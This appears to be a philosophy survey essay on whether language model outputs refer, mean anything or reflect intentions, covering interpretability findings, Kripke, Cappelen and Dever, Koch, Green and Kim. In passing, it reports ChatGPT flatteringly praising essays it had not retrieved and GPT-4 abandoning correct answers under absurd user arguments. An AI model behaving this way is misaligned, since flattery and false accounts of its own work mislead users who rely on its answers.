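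In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) applied a stricter standard to openly available Qwen-3 models. They counted a state as a plan only if it causes the model to produce both a particular later word or concept and earlier words that suit it. One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. The largest model they examined in detail, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always produced "a". In the larger models, switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had gone wrong, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely.

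The results for poetry were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used a new rhyme about 40% of the time. The largest model ordinarily rhymed successfully about 60% of the time. However, the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The models had a target rhyme, but it seldom affected their choice of words more than a few words ahead.

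Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found an even sharper contrast between the information a model contains and the information it uses. They tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the estimate came from only five pairs of prompts. In every other model the effect was close to zero, and those models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

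These findings also bear on another argument that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić follow a tradition in which forming an intention commits an agent to an outcome and narrows what the agent considers afterwards. They doubt that a system that simply picks the highest-scoring text has such commitments. The rabbit features did something similar over one line, settling its ending and narrowing the choice of words before it. But that commitment is very brief, and it concerns a word rather than something the model is trying to communicate.

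In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether a model can tell an intended output from an accidental one, as a person can after saying "rats" for "cats". He inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, and in its next reply the model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" earlier in the model's processing, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the visible text.

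The ability is unreliable. When Lindsey inserted a concept into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in a related test, the models noticed and correctly named it only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with large open models and found that the models could often detect that something was wrong but could not say what. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, recorded no false alarms and traced the ability mainly to training after pretraining. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require speakers to be able to report their implicit attitudes. Their argument depends more on the states existing and influencing the output.

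The Texas features come close to meeting the definition. They correspond to a particular thing, their effects vary with facts about that thing, and they help explain the answer. This is enough to undermine the claim that a model trained to predict tokens can have beliefs only about tokens. A system trained towards a goal can learn about things other than that goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but most of what people believe is not about reproduction.

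Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the features correspond to the word "Texas" and not to the place. Hanna and Ameisen themselves say that their planning features seem simply to represent the planned word. There is some evidence that such features are not tied to one spelling, since in Spanish sentences the features for the planned noun responded to the English word for the same thing. But a feature shared by two languages might still reflect how people write about octopuses and not octopuses themselves. Cappelen and Dever, on the other side of the debate, also warn that a label such as "dog snout" comes from the researchers. Experiments that change the features can show that a label predicts what the model will do, but showing what the feature is about also requires a theory of reference.

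The definition also requires a thought that explains the output and has a whole proposition as its content, such as the thought that Austin is the capital of Texas. In the Dallas case, the chain from Texas to Austin may count as such a thought. The "rabbit" features do not, because planning to end a line with "rabbit" is not planning to tell anyone anything. There is even less evidence of Gricean intentions, which are about an audience. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that a probe could detect from the internal states of six models whether a user who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation, although three of the six did not act on this by default. This suggests that models represent what their users are trying to do, but it doesn't show that a model intends its users to recognise the model's own aims.

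### From answers to intentions

Cappelen and Dever think we can know that ChatGPT has intentions without looking inside it. Their "Whole Hog" argument starts from the ordinary observation that if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that the capital is Paris. They then add that anyone who reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anyone who knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

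They offer the connections as good evidence, not as necessary truths. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. Likewise, they say, stories about an octopus show only that our evidence could mislead us. On the opening observation, they argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and put our reliability at well over 99%. People soon saw through ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but hundreds of millions have talked to ChatGPT and still describe it as understanding them.

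That figure comes mostly from easy cases, such as other people, dogs and refrigerators. Someone who never confuses an apple with a brick may still be fooled by a wax apple. ELIZA was a poor imitation, so seeing through it is little evidence that people would see through a good one. Developers train chatbots on what people write and then on what people prefer to read, so chatbots would probably produce many of the signs we use to recognise a mind whether or not they had one.

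Stone and Stojnić object that the argument leaves the most important thing unexplained. Engineers know a good deal about how ChatGPT works, but Cappelen and Dever do not say what in that process would be a communicative intention, or where Grice went wrong if his account doesn't fit. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people knew others had intentions long before they knew anything about brains. They also partly explain how a model could have aims. Training keeps the settings that score well and weakens those that score badly, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. Because most of the writers in the training data were trying to say true things, they argue, the model ends up aiming at truth.

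This account gives a model general aims at best. An aim of telling the truth does not determine what the model intends to convey to a particular reader with a particular sentence. The same reasoning would also give ChatGPT the aim of pleasing people, because the human raters used in training often prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. That aim fits ChatGPT's praise for essays by Guinzburg that it had not retrieved.

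Another difficulty is that Cappelen and Dever infer ChatGPT's intention from what it says. They start from the observation that ChatGPT tells us that Paris is the capital of France, which already assumes that the output has a certain content. This may be a reasonable way to find out that ChatGPT has intentions, but it could not settle a disagreement about what an output says, because the intention would be inferred from one of the disputed readings.

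## Whether a model's words inherit reference from the linguistic community

Most people who use the name "Napoleon" got it from others who had never met him either. If a name can keep its reference as it passes between people who know little about its bearer, perhaps it can also keep it when it passes into a language model through training text. That depends on what each new user must contribute.

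### Kripke's chain and the aardvark

Saul Kripke gave the standard account of how names pass between speakers in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970 that he published as a book in 1980. He was arguing against descriptivism, the view, going back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whatever best fits the description speakers associate with it. On Kripke's account, somebody first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, as parents name a baby. The parents use the name with their friends, who use it with other people, and so on down a chain of speakers. A man at the far end of the chain may have heard of Richard Feynman in a marketplace, forgotten who mentioned him, and know only that he was a famous physicist. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, but the man still refers to Feynman because the chain goes back to Feynman.

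Kripke added that a person who receives a name must intend, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. The name reached the owner through a chain that leads back to the emperor, but the owner's sentence "Napoleon is hungry" is about the aardvark. So a causal connection with earlier uses is not always enough to preserve reference. Kripke did not work out exactly what the intention involves, and said he was offering a better picture of reference, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

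### One false sentence about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this picture to language models through Luke, the friend who sends a text message about Peano. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a very short article just before sending the message. The article says only that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, Mandelkern and Linzen judge that he has said something false about Peano. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his information, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. So Luke refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about Peano is false and he could not tell the two men apart.

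Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke could be wrong even in believing that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". If everyone who knew either man had called him "Georg Kreisel", and later writers had introduced the names we use, Luke would still refer to Peano.

Suppose that a model trained on the same article outputs the same sentence. People who deny that its words refer often point out that the model has never met Peano, has no reliable information about him and couldn't pick him out. All of this is true of Luke too, so it can't be what prevents a word from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen respond to the argument that a model receives only form by saying that its training text consists of strings people had already used to refer to things, and that this history can determine reference even if the user doesn't know it. Luke, for example, wrongly thinks the history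 of his word leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that he can write about Peano. This is good evidence that text can provide enough contact with the world for reference. But Izzy plainly wants things and means to say things, so his case doesn't show that a user without intentions could refer.

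Mandelkern and Linzen think the central question is whether a model belongs to a speech community. Belonging may require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have that intention.

### Weak deference and membership

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the name "weak deference" for a principle they attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen. It holds that a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the expression by interacting with a linguistic community that has a history of using it with that meaning. Their quotation from Mandelkern and Linzen is worded more strongly than the published paper. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the principle because someone who calls their aardvark "Napoleon" acquired the name in this way but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. They conclude that a borrowed name keeps its reference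 only if the borrower intends it to.

The aardvark example refutes the principle as they state it, but it doesn't establish their conclusion. The owner intended to give the name to a pet, so the example shows that an intention to rename something can break the chain. It leaves open what happens when a user has no intention either way. One could amend the principle to say that a use keeps its conventional meaning unless the user intends otherwise. A model without intentions would satisfy that condition automatically, but so would a parrot that had picked up "Napoleon" from its owner. If the condition seems too easy to meet, then interacting with a community has to involve more than exposure to its words.

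Millière and Buckner warn against making membership in the linguistic community trivial. They point out that Putnam also expected speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else, and they want experiments on whether models can meet such conditions. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on the fact that chatbots converse in ordinary ways. People in a community also correct one another and pass words on. Chatbots pass words on and accept corrections, though a correction in one conversation usually doesn't change the model itself.

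Suppose that Luke had learned about Peano from a chatbot instead of an article. It is hard to believe that his message would then have been about nobody. If Kripke's condition is right, and Luke intends to use the name with the same reference as his source, then his "Peano" refers to Peano only if the chatbot's does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Luke intends to follow mathematicians in general, and that the chatbot only passed their use of the name on to him, as a printing press might have done. The chatbot would then be part of the chain connecting Luke to Peano, but not a member of the linguistic community.

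### What a word's history can explain

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag rejects "naive externalism", the view that a word's history in general explains its reference. He argues that explaining something means showing why it is so rather than something else, which requires citing a difference between the two. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis, his untreated syphilis explains why he has it and two friends who never had syphilis don't, but not why he developed it and another untreated patient didn't.

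Ostertag accepts that history explains why "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and not to XYZ, since people on Earth have never come across XYZ. But history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever pointed at contained oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both. Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists doesn't solve the problem, because chemists don't apply the word only to pure H₂O. The philosopher Michael Weisberg observed that a chemist who wants a warm water bath and one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes ask for different things when they ask for water. A naive externalist would also have to explain, without mentioning anything in our minds, how the rest of us defer to the right uses.

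This is a serious difficulty for any attempt to explain reference by causal contact alone. Names have the same problem, since the history of "Peano" leads back to his parents as well as to him. But a model does not have to give "water" its reference, because English speakers did that long ago. Presumably something about them, such as their interest in a liquid they could drink, made the word refer to water and not to oxygen. Mandelkern and Linzen write of histories of "referential use", which assumes that the earlier users succeeded in referring. The question for a model is whether a word keeps its reference when the model acquires it from those users.

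Ostertag points out that Kripke used causal language loosely for the chain of communication as a whole, but described each link in terms of what the receiver intends. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### The internalist rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They think that the pair's examples, names and natural kind words such as "water", give a misleading impression of language as a whole. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" have histories of use too, but Baggio and Murphy hold that those histories lead back to concepts, not to entities or events in the world. "Here" and "us" need a speaker who is in some place and belongs to some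 group, and it is not clear where a model is when it outputs "here".

Baggio and Murphy also object more generally that words never refer on their own. People use words to refer, and the mind of a speaker or hearer connects "Peano" with a man. Luke's message and the ants' pattern give a reader the same visual evidence, and Baggio and Murphy think the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. If they are right, Luke's words don't refer on their own any more than a model's do, but Luke has intentions and a picture of the world to make up for this. Baggio and Murphy think that models lack the necessary mental structures.

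They ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would have any philosophical importance, even if it wrote as accurately and fluently as one trained on Wikipedia. They consider the answer obvious, and presumably they mean no. But their opponents can use the example too. As with Twin Earth, an externalist can say that "Peano" refers to nobody in the first model's output, because nobody in its history used the name, and that it refers to Peano in the second's, even if the two outputs match letter for letter.

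Baggio and Murphy doubt that a model is a member of a linguistic community. They suggest that the character it plays in a conversation might be a better candidate, although they think this character can't refer either. They propose that an AI's summary of papers on electrons can be about electrons without the AI referring to them. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the summary is true.

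### Whether anyone has to defer

Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, argue that Kripke's condition was a mistake even for people. They imagine Alfred, an anarchist whose neighbours have a noisy baby called Alpha. Alfred has read and understood Kripke, but he refuses to defer to anyone and has trained himself never to form the intention to preserve reference that Kripke describes. When he complains that Alpha makes a ruckus at night, he is obviously still talking about the baby. They also imagine a linguist who never forms this intention because she thinks the idea of reference is incoherent, but whose words refer just as well as anyone else's.

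On their view, neither the aardvark nor the history of "Madagascar" supports the condition. The aardvark case perhaps shows that an intention to rename something can change a word's reference, but it doesn't follow that keeping the reference requires an intention to keep it. The reference of "Madagascar" shifted to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood what local people were using the word for, not because he had decided to use it differently from them.

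Cappelen and Deutsch reject deference to experts for similar reasons. A person who believes that religious gurus are the real authorities on arthritis can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. And a leading expert on the disease may speak only Mandarin and have no influence on what the English word means. They accept that we should rely on experts to find out whether something is an elm or a case of arthritis, but they think this reliance has nothing to do with what makes our words refer.

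If they are right, the usual reason for excluding models disappears. But Alfred isn't much like a model, because he has given up only one intention and still wants to complain about the baby next door. That desire explains what he says, which is all that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require for an implicit intention. His case shows that people can refer without intending to defer, but anyone who claims that models with no intentions at all can refer needs a further argument.

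### Training in place of intention

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and asks what Kripke's condition is for. Koch distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names they have already learned automatically, so he thinks it is enough that they don't intend to use them differently. But when a person first learns a name, something has to ensure that their future uses will continue other people's earlier uses, and in people an intention does this.

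Koch argues that training ties a model's words to their established use. Developers build models to apply words as people apply them in the training texts, and a model cannot decide to use "Napoleon" for something else. Kripke wanted to rule out inherited reference for people who depart from the established use, and a system that cannot depart from it meets that condition. Koch notes that this is true because of how developers build current models, and that someone could build a system that departed from human usage. He thinks a similar argument would work on Gareth Evans's rival theory, according to which a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it. The argument covers only names that people already use, so names that a model coins need a separate explanation.

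In one sense, a chatbot can use "Napoleon" for an aardvark. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, a reply that recommends termites is about the aardvark, not the emperor. This fits Koch's account, which allows that a chatbot may borrow a name from a user's message as well as from its training texts. The user did the naming, and the chatbot's use goes back to hers. But the example means that training can't permanently tie each name to a single thing. At best, training makes the model continue whichever earlier use is relevant in the conversation.

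Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), agrees that the words in a model's output refer, but thinks that Koch's argument for this is needlessly controversial. He doubts that models use words just as people do. Models represent words as vectors, which people may not do, and a model without perception can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Green also thinks that Koch requires too little of speakers for them to refer. If a woman who had been talking about Obama insisted that she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to him.

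Green starts instead from what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. A person can do this without understanding the words. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The words would still have their usual meaning, and he might say something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settled on a floor in the shape of that sentence would not form words, because grammar played no part in how it fell. Since there is strong evidence that models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the words they produce have their usual meanings.

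Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that he was comparing what people and models do with names, not how they do it. He replies to the beach ball example that the causal theory was designed to allow for speakers who can't recognise what they are talking about. He then argues that a phatic act does require an intention, since Austin said that the speaker must utter the words *as* belonging to the language. A woman who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" hasn't said "go". Koch also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka" when, unknown to him, somebody has that name. Even if he uses the name grammatically, he hasn't referred to that person.

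The cough, like the wave that wrote a poem, is a poor test because it lacks both an intention and a connection with earlier uses of the word. "Buguhajorishka" is a better objection because it shows that being good at grammar doesn't connect a name with anyone. Green could reply that Koch's invention is a different word from the person's name, since no earlier use of that name led him to it. This reply seems right, but it reintroduces the chain of use. Green's account remains distinctive in that the chain doesn't have to begin with a naming, so it can include words that don't name anything.

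### "Justice", "not" and "tall"

Koch extends his argument from names to words for kinds. Kripke thought that people could have introduced "gold" by pointing at some samples and meaning the substance that nearly all of them were made of. Later speakers pass the word on as they would a name. Drawing on work by Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch includes words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", as long as the samples belong to some reasonably objective type.

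"Justice" may not qualify, because people disagree about which arrangements are just, and it is controversial whether the ones they call just have an objective type in common. The word has a history of use, but we don't know what it leads back to. If the practice of the whole community gives "justice" its meaning, a model might inherit the meaning along with the word. But if each speaker has to have the concept, as internalists believe, a model has to have it too.

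"Not" has a meaning because of what it does to sentences, since "It is not raining" is true exactly when "It is raining" is not. It doesn't refer to anything, and nobody could have introduced it by pointing. Green's account applies to it easily. The argument from Peano is harder to extend to "not", because it depends on how ignorant a person can be and still use a word with its normal meaning. Luke can be wrong about almost everything to do with Peano and still refer to him. But if he regularly accepted both a sentence and its negation, we would suspect that he meant something else by "not", or nothing, rather than that he had false beliefs about negation. So with "not", the user's own pattern of inference seems to matter as well as the community's. This should be less of an obstacle for a model than never having met Peano, since, as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, connections between words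 are exactly what a language model learns.

A model could inherit the standing meaning of "tall" and still not say anything definite with "Malik is quite tall", because the word's history doesn't settle whom Malik is being compared with. We can't defer to experts either, because, as Cappelen and Deutsch remark, there are no experts on tallness. Green has a similar example, "The metal is not warm enough", which might be about keeping a plate of food warm or about working iron. He doesn't expect a model to settle which, but suggests that for many purposes the people in the conversation can do so.

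## Cappelen and Dever's externalism without human-centred conditions

Kripke's condition on borrowing a name came from thinking about people, the only speakers he had to consider. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect that theories of reference contain many such conditions, which describe how humans happen to refer but aren't necessary for reference. They ask what would remain of externalism without those conditions, and whether a machine could satisfy it. The book predates ChatGPT, which they now regard as a full cognitive agent, but its argument doesn't depend on machines having beliefs or intentions.

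### A credit score of 550

Cappelen and Dever's main example is Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage. The bank turns her down within minutes because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. No person took part in the decision. SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network, calculated the score from information about her. When Lucie asks what the number means, the bank answers that it represents how creditworthy she is, and she then asks what makes it mean that.

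An engineer could show Lucie every step of the calculation from her records to her score of 550. This would explain why her score isn't 700, but not why the number measures creditworthiness rather than, say, her resemblance to customers the bank disliked. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the explanation depends partly on facts outside the program. They also invent Alfred, an AI specialist who thinks such programs work well enough without philosophers' help. Their reply to him is that people who use these programs to decide on loans, diagnoses or criminal suspects assume that the outputs concern the things they care about, and that well-written code doesn't guarantee this.

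Cappelen and Dever take a theory that works for people and look for the conditions that only people could meet. They ask what each condition achieves in the human case, then replace it with a more general one that achieves the same thing. A machine may meet the general condition in a different way from people. Cappelen and Dever complain that philosophers who imagine alien languages usually give the aliens beliefs and desires like ours, or else, as Donald Davidson did, deny that very different aliens could have a language.

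This method could easily attribute content too widely. If we remove every condition that SmartCredit fails to meet, its outputs will count as having content, but so might the lines traced by Putnam's ant. Cappelen and Dever need a reason to keep some conditions and drop others, which they take from a principle about knowledge.

### Whose knowledge counts

Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007 that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that maximises that person's knowledge. Davidson's older principle of charity was to interpret people so that most of their beliefs are true. Suppose a man sees a stranger across a room and is convinced that he can read her life story in her face. He forms dozens of beliefs about her, nearly all of them false, but by coincidence they are all true of another woman, whom he has never met. On Davidson's principle, he would be thinking about the other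 woman. Williamson's principle avoids this result because the man's beliefs would be true of her only by luck and so wouldn't be knowledge, whereas he does know a few things about the woman in front of him, such as where she is standing.

In this form, the principle is little help with SmartCredit, which may not know anything. If it knows nothing on any interpretation, the principle gives no reason to prefer one over another. Since people use such programs to find things out for themselves, Cappelen and Dever instead take the correct account of a machine's outputs to be the one that maximises the interpreter's knowledge. They apply this version mainly to theories of content, asking which theory would let us learn the most from machines, and apply it to particular outputs only through that theory.

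Cappelen and Dever compare two possible contents in an example about bitcoin speculators. A similar case, with invented figures, shows why knowledge and truth can favour different interpretations. Suppose SmartCredit labels 100 applicants "high risk", which could mean either that the applicant is likely to default on a loan or that the applicant speculates in bitcoin. Of the 100, 90 are likely to default and 95 speculate in bitcoin, because it happens to be popular in their town, but SmartCredit has no information about bitcoin.

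If only truth mattered, the bitcoin interpretation would be better, since it gives the banker 95 true beliefs and the default interpretation gives 90. But a banker who relied on the bitcoin interpretation would be right by luck, and would be wrong about nearly everyone in the next town, where there is no craze. Beliefs about default would still be mostly right there, because training made the network sensitive to signs of default. If we count the banker's 90 true beliefs about default as knowledge, the default interpretation provides 90 pieces of knowledge and the bitcoin interpretation provides none.

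The result also depends on who is interpreting. Suppose SmartCredit did respond to bitcoin payments, because they often precede a default. A tax inspector looking for undeclared profits might then learn more from the bitcoin interpretation, while the banker still learned more from the other. In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, Mścisławski (2022) reports that Cappelen and Dever do take what an output is about to depend on the interpreter's aims. This makes it harder to say that an output has one determinate content. Cappelen and Dever could give priority to the purpose for which the bank uses the program, but that would mean ignoring some interpreters' knowledge.

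### How training could give "high risk" a meaning

On Kripke's account, people use samples to attach a word such as "gold" to a kind, a step Cappelen and Dever call anchoring, and then pass the word on. SmartCredit doesn't fit Kripke's description of either step. It never looked at a group of borrowers and decided to call people like that "high risk", and it didn't learn the phrase in conversation from someone whose usage it intended to follow. The engineers have intentions, but the network's way of sorting applicants didn't exist until after training, and it may not match what they had in mind.

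Cappelen and Dever find a more general kind of anchoring in training. Engineers give the network records of past borrowers and the outcomes of their loans. Whenever the network's output doesn't match the outcome, an automatic procedure adjusts its weights. This does some of what pointing at samples did for "gold". It connects the output with actual cases, without anyone having to intend anything on the network's behalf, so later outputs can be right or wrong.

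This makes correctness depend heavily on what the trainers accept as the right answer, as Mścisławski notes. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list a few borrowers as defaulters because they had moved house and their letters came back. These few bad records wouldn't make "high risk" apply to people who move house, just as a few lumps of pyrite among the samples wouldn't make "gold" apply to pyrite. But if half the listed defaulters had only moved house, it would be much less clear which kind the training had anchored. The principle about knowledge can help as long as most of the records are sound, because the bank then learns more by taking the outputs to be about default, and sometimes mistaken, than by taking them to be about default or moving house.

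Another complication that Cappelen and Dever consider is the scoring rule, the formula that determines how heavily training penalises an error. Suppose a network gives a borrower probability p of defaulting, and she does default. Two common rules give these penalties:

Brier score: (1 − p)²

Log loss: −ln p

If the network had assigned a probability of 10%, the Brier penalty would be 0.81 and the log penalty about 2.3. At 1%, the Brier penalty would rise by only about a fifth, to 0.98, while the log penalty would double to about 4.6. Training with log loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. If two networks were trained on the same records with different scoring rules, one could classify Lucie as high risk and the other not.

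If the scoring rule helped determine what "high risk" meant, the two networks' outputs might not conflict, because the phrase would mean something different in each. A bank that ran both networks would reasonably reject this, and there is good reason to think that both outputs concern the chance of default. Under either rule, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the proportion of such borrowers who default. Both rules therefore reward accuracy about the same thing, and at least one of the networks is wrong about Lucie.

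### What makes a record Lucie's

For names, Cappelen and Dever use a different theory, François Recanati's theory of mental files. A mental file is a store of information that a person treats as being about one thing. Recanati holds that what a file is about depends on how the information reaches the person, not on whether it is true. Someone who watches a stranger at a party and gets her age, job and nationality wrong still has a file about her. Recanati calls relations such as seeing someone "epistemically rewarding", because they let a person gain information about a thing.

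Cappelen and Dever combine this with Gareth Evans's idea of a dominant source, which Evans illustrated with a story. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Some fifty years later, a stranger settles nearby, and a few old villagers mistake him for Turnip. The younger villagers pick up the name from them and learn a great deal about the stranger. Evans held that once the old villagers have died, "Turnip" refers to the stranger, even though the chain of use goes back to the young man. The name's reference has changed without anyone intending it. This explanation is useful for a theory of machines because it appeals to where the villagers' information came from, not to a decision about the name.

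Cappelen and Dever conclude that a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information given to the system in training. Suppose a bank keeps a record with 40 entries under Lucie's name. If three entries come from another customer's account by mistake, the record is about Lucie and contains three errors. If 38 do, the record is more plausibly about the other customer, whatever name appears at the top. If the entries are split evenly, there may be no fact about which customer the record is about.

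Counting entries is only a rough guide to dominance, which Evans said depends on why the person is interested in the thing as well as on the amount of information. A machine may have no interests of its own. In the spirit of Cappelen and Dever's method, we could substitute its users' interests, but then what a record is about would again depend on who is reading it.

Taken literally, the principle doesn't cover Lucie, because SmartCredit receives the information about her when she applies, after training has ended. But the principle gives only one way a system can denote something. It seems natural to extend it to information that people supply while using the program, and this extension matters even more for language models.

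### From two parts to something true or false

A list containing Lucie and the category "high risk" isn't true or false. To get a claim, something has to apply the category to her, which philosophers call predication. Scott Soames and Peter Hanks have argued that propositions don't represent anything by themselves, and that representation comes from acts in which thinkers predicate properties of things. On this account, SmartCredit would have to perform a mental act, and we would still need to explain how it could.

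Cappelen and Dever respond with the hypothesis that a human act is predication because it has the function of producing judgements that guide action. A program can do something with a similar function, however its designers built it. For example, SmartCredit's pairing of Lucie with "high risk" leads the bank to refuse her a mortgage. A screen that displayed all the applicants' names beside a list of all the risk categories would guide nobody, because it wouldn't apply any category to anyone.

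A program's function can change, however. Suppose the bank used to assess debts with its scores, but now uses high scores to find people with money to invest in a new product. Cappelen and Dever accept that the goals of AI systems shift and that a theory of content has to allow for this. But if every change of use changed the content, the bank could make a false output true by finding another use for it. It seems better to say that the function explains only why the output applies a category to a person, and that training determines which category.

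Cappelen and Dever also distinguish predication from commitment. A bank employee could enter imaginary details to test SmartCredit. The program would still apply a category to an applicant, but the bank wouldn't be committed to anything about a real person. Cappelen and Dever sketch how one might study commitment in machines, although Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category even for people.

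### From SmartCredit to a chatbot

SmartCredit performs one task, and its engineers trained it on cases with known outcomes. A language model's training text includes "high risk" in loan agreements, medical leaflets and avalanche warnings, and nobody gives the model a sample of high-risk people during pretraining. So this part of Cappelen and Dever's account doesn't carry over directly. It may not need to, because English speakers gave the phrase its meaning long ago, and Koch explains how training could make a model continue their use. By contrast, the words on SmartCredit's screen are just a label that the engineers chose, and they could have used a red light instead.

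The principle of the dominant source carries over more easily. Nearly everything in a model's training text that describes Madrid as a capital comes from the Spanish city, by way of reporters, historians and travellers, and not from the town in Iowa. English grammar is also partly responsible for predication, since "Madrid is the capital of Spain" already applies a description to a city. Whether an output has the function of informing anyone depends on the conversation, because the same sentence could answer a question or be a line in a play the user asked for.

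The principle about knowledge is harder to apply, because people ask chatbots for recipes, proofs, jokes and consolation, while the people who use SmartCredit all want to know roughly the same thing. When a user asks a factual question, we can still compare interpretations by what the user would learn from the answer. But a user who asks for a limerick may learn nothing from it on any interpretation, even though the limerick is in English. For such cases, the theory has to assess general rules for interpreting chatbots, not single outputs.

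Mścisławski praises the book's clarity but complains that Cappelen and Dever switch theories without sufficient justification. They could answer that predicates, names and predication are different problems, and that they wanted to demonstrate a method rather than defend one theory. But the choice of theory can affect whether an output is true. Suppose a model, like Luke, has no information about Peano except that he proved arithmetic incomplete. On Kripke's account, if the model repeats this, its output is false. The information arguably comes from Gödel, though, and if the name denotes the dominant source, the output is about Gödel and true. Actual models are trained on so much text about both men that the two accounts would assign this name the same referent, but they may differ on the name of an obscure person whom most of the training text confuses with someone else.

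Mścisławski also regrets that the book never explains what content is, and that Cappelen and Dever don't say whether a theory that fails for current systems might succeed with better technology. The first complaint seems less serious, since we can investigate what makes an output be about Lucie without first settling what propositions are. The second matters more for chatbots. If Kripke's account fails for SmartCredit because the program learns nothing through conversation, a machine that people do talk to might satisfy it with fewer changes.

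### Kim's argument that GPT-4 means nothing yet

In *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, Kim accepts that the right account of a machine's outputs maximises the user's knowledge, and argues from this that GPT-4's outputs mean nothing. The argument relies on Williamson's view that knowledge must be safe. A belief is safe only if the person couldn't easily have formed a false belief on a similar basis. If someone reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right, their belief is true but not safe.

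Kim cites two findings from 2023. Wang and colleagues found that after giving a correct answer, GPT-4 was likely to accept its negation if the user replied with an absurdly bad argument. Konstantine Arkoudas found that GPT-4 could state facts about a mathematical theory correctly and then make serious mistakes when applying the theory to simple questions. Kim thinks GPT-4 is probably unreliable in many more situations and that users don't know which ones, so the beliefs they form from its outputs are unsafe even when it is right. Since users would gain no knowledge by treating the outputs as meaningful, Kim concludes that the outputs don't yet mean anything. As a remedy, he proposes more openness about how models perform, including the results of companies' private studies.

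The evidence is old, and current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was. Kim allows for this by saying "yet", but the argument would have a problem even if models hadn't improved. A belief is safe if the person couldn't easily have gone wrong, whether or not she knows that. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Spain, reads "Madrid" and closes the window. She hasn't tried to argue the model out of its answer, and its failures in mathematics don't show that it could easily have named the wrong city. If the model reliably answers simple questions about capitals, her belief can be knowledge even if nobody has yet worked out where the model is unreliable. Kim would have to show that the failures are so scattered that even this answer could easily have been wrong.

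Even if users gained no knowledge from GPT-4, it isn't clear that its outputs would be meaningless. Users would gain no knowledge whether we treated the outputs as meaningful or meaningless, so the principle wouldn't favour either interpretation. Kim could say that we shouldn't attribute meaning unless doing so has some benefit. But then if a newspaper printed so many falsehoods that nobody could learn anything from it, its sentences would be meaningless, when in fact they would be meaningful and mostly false.

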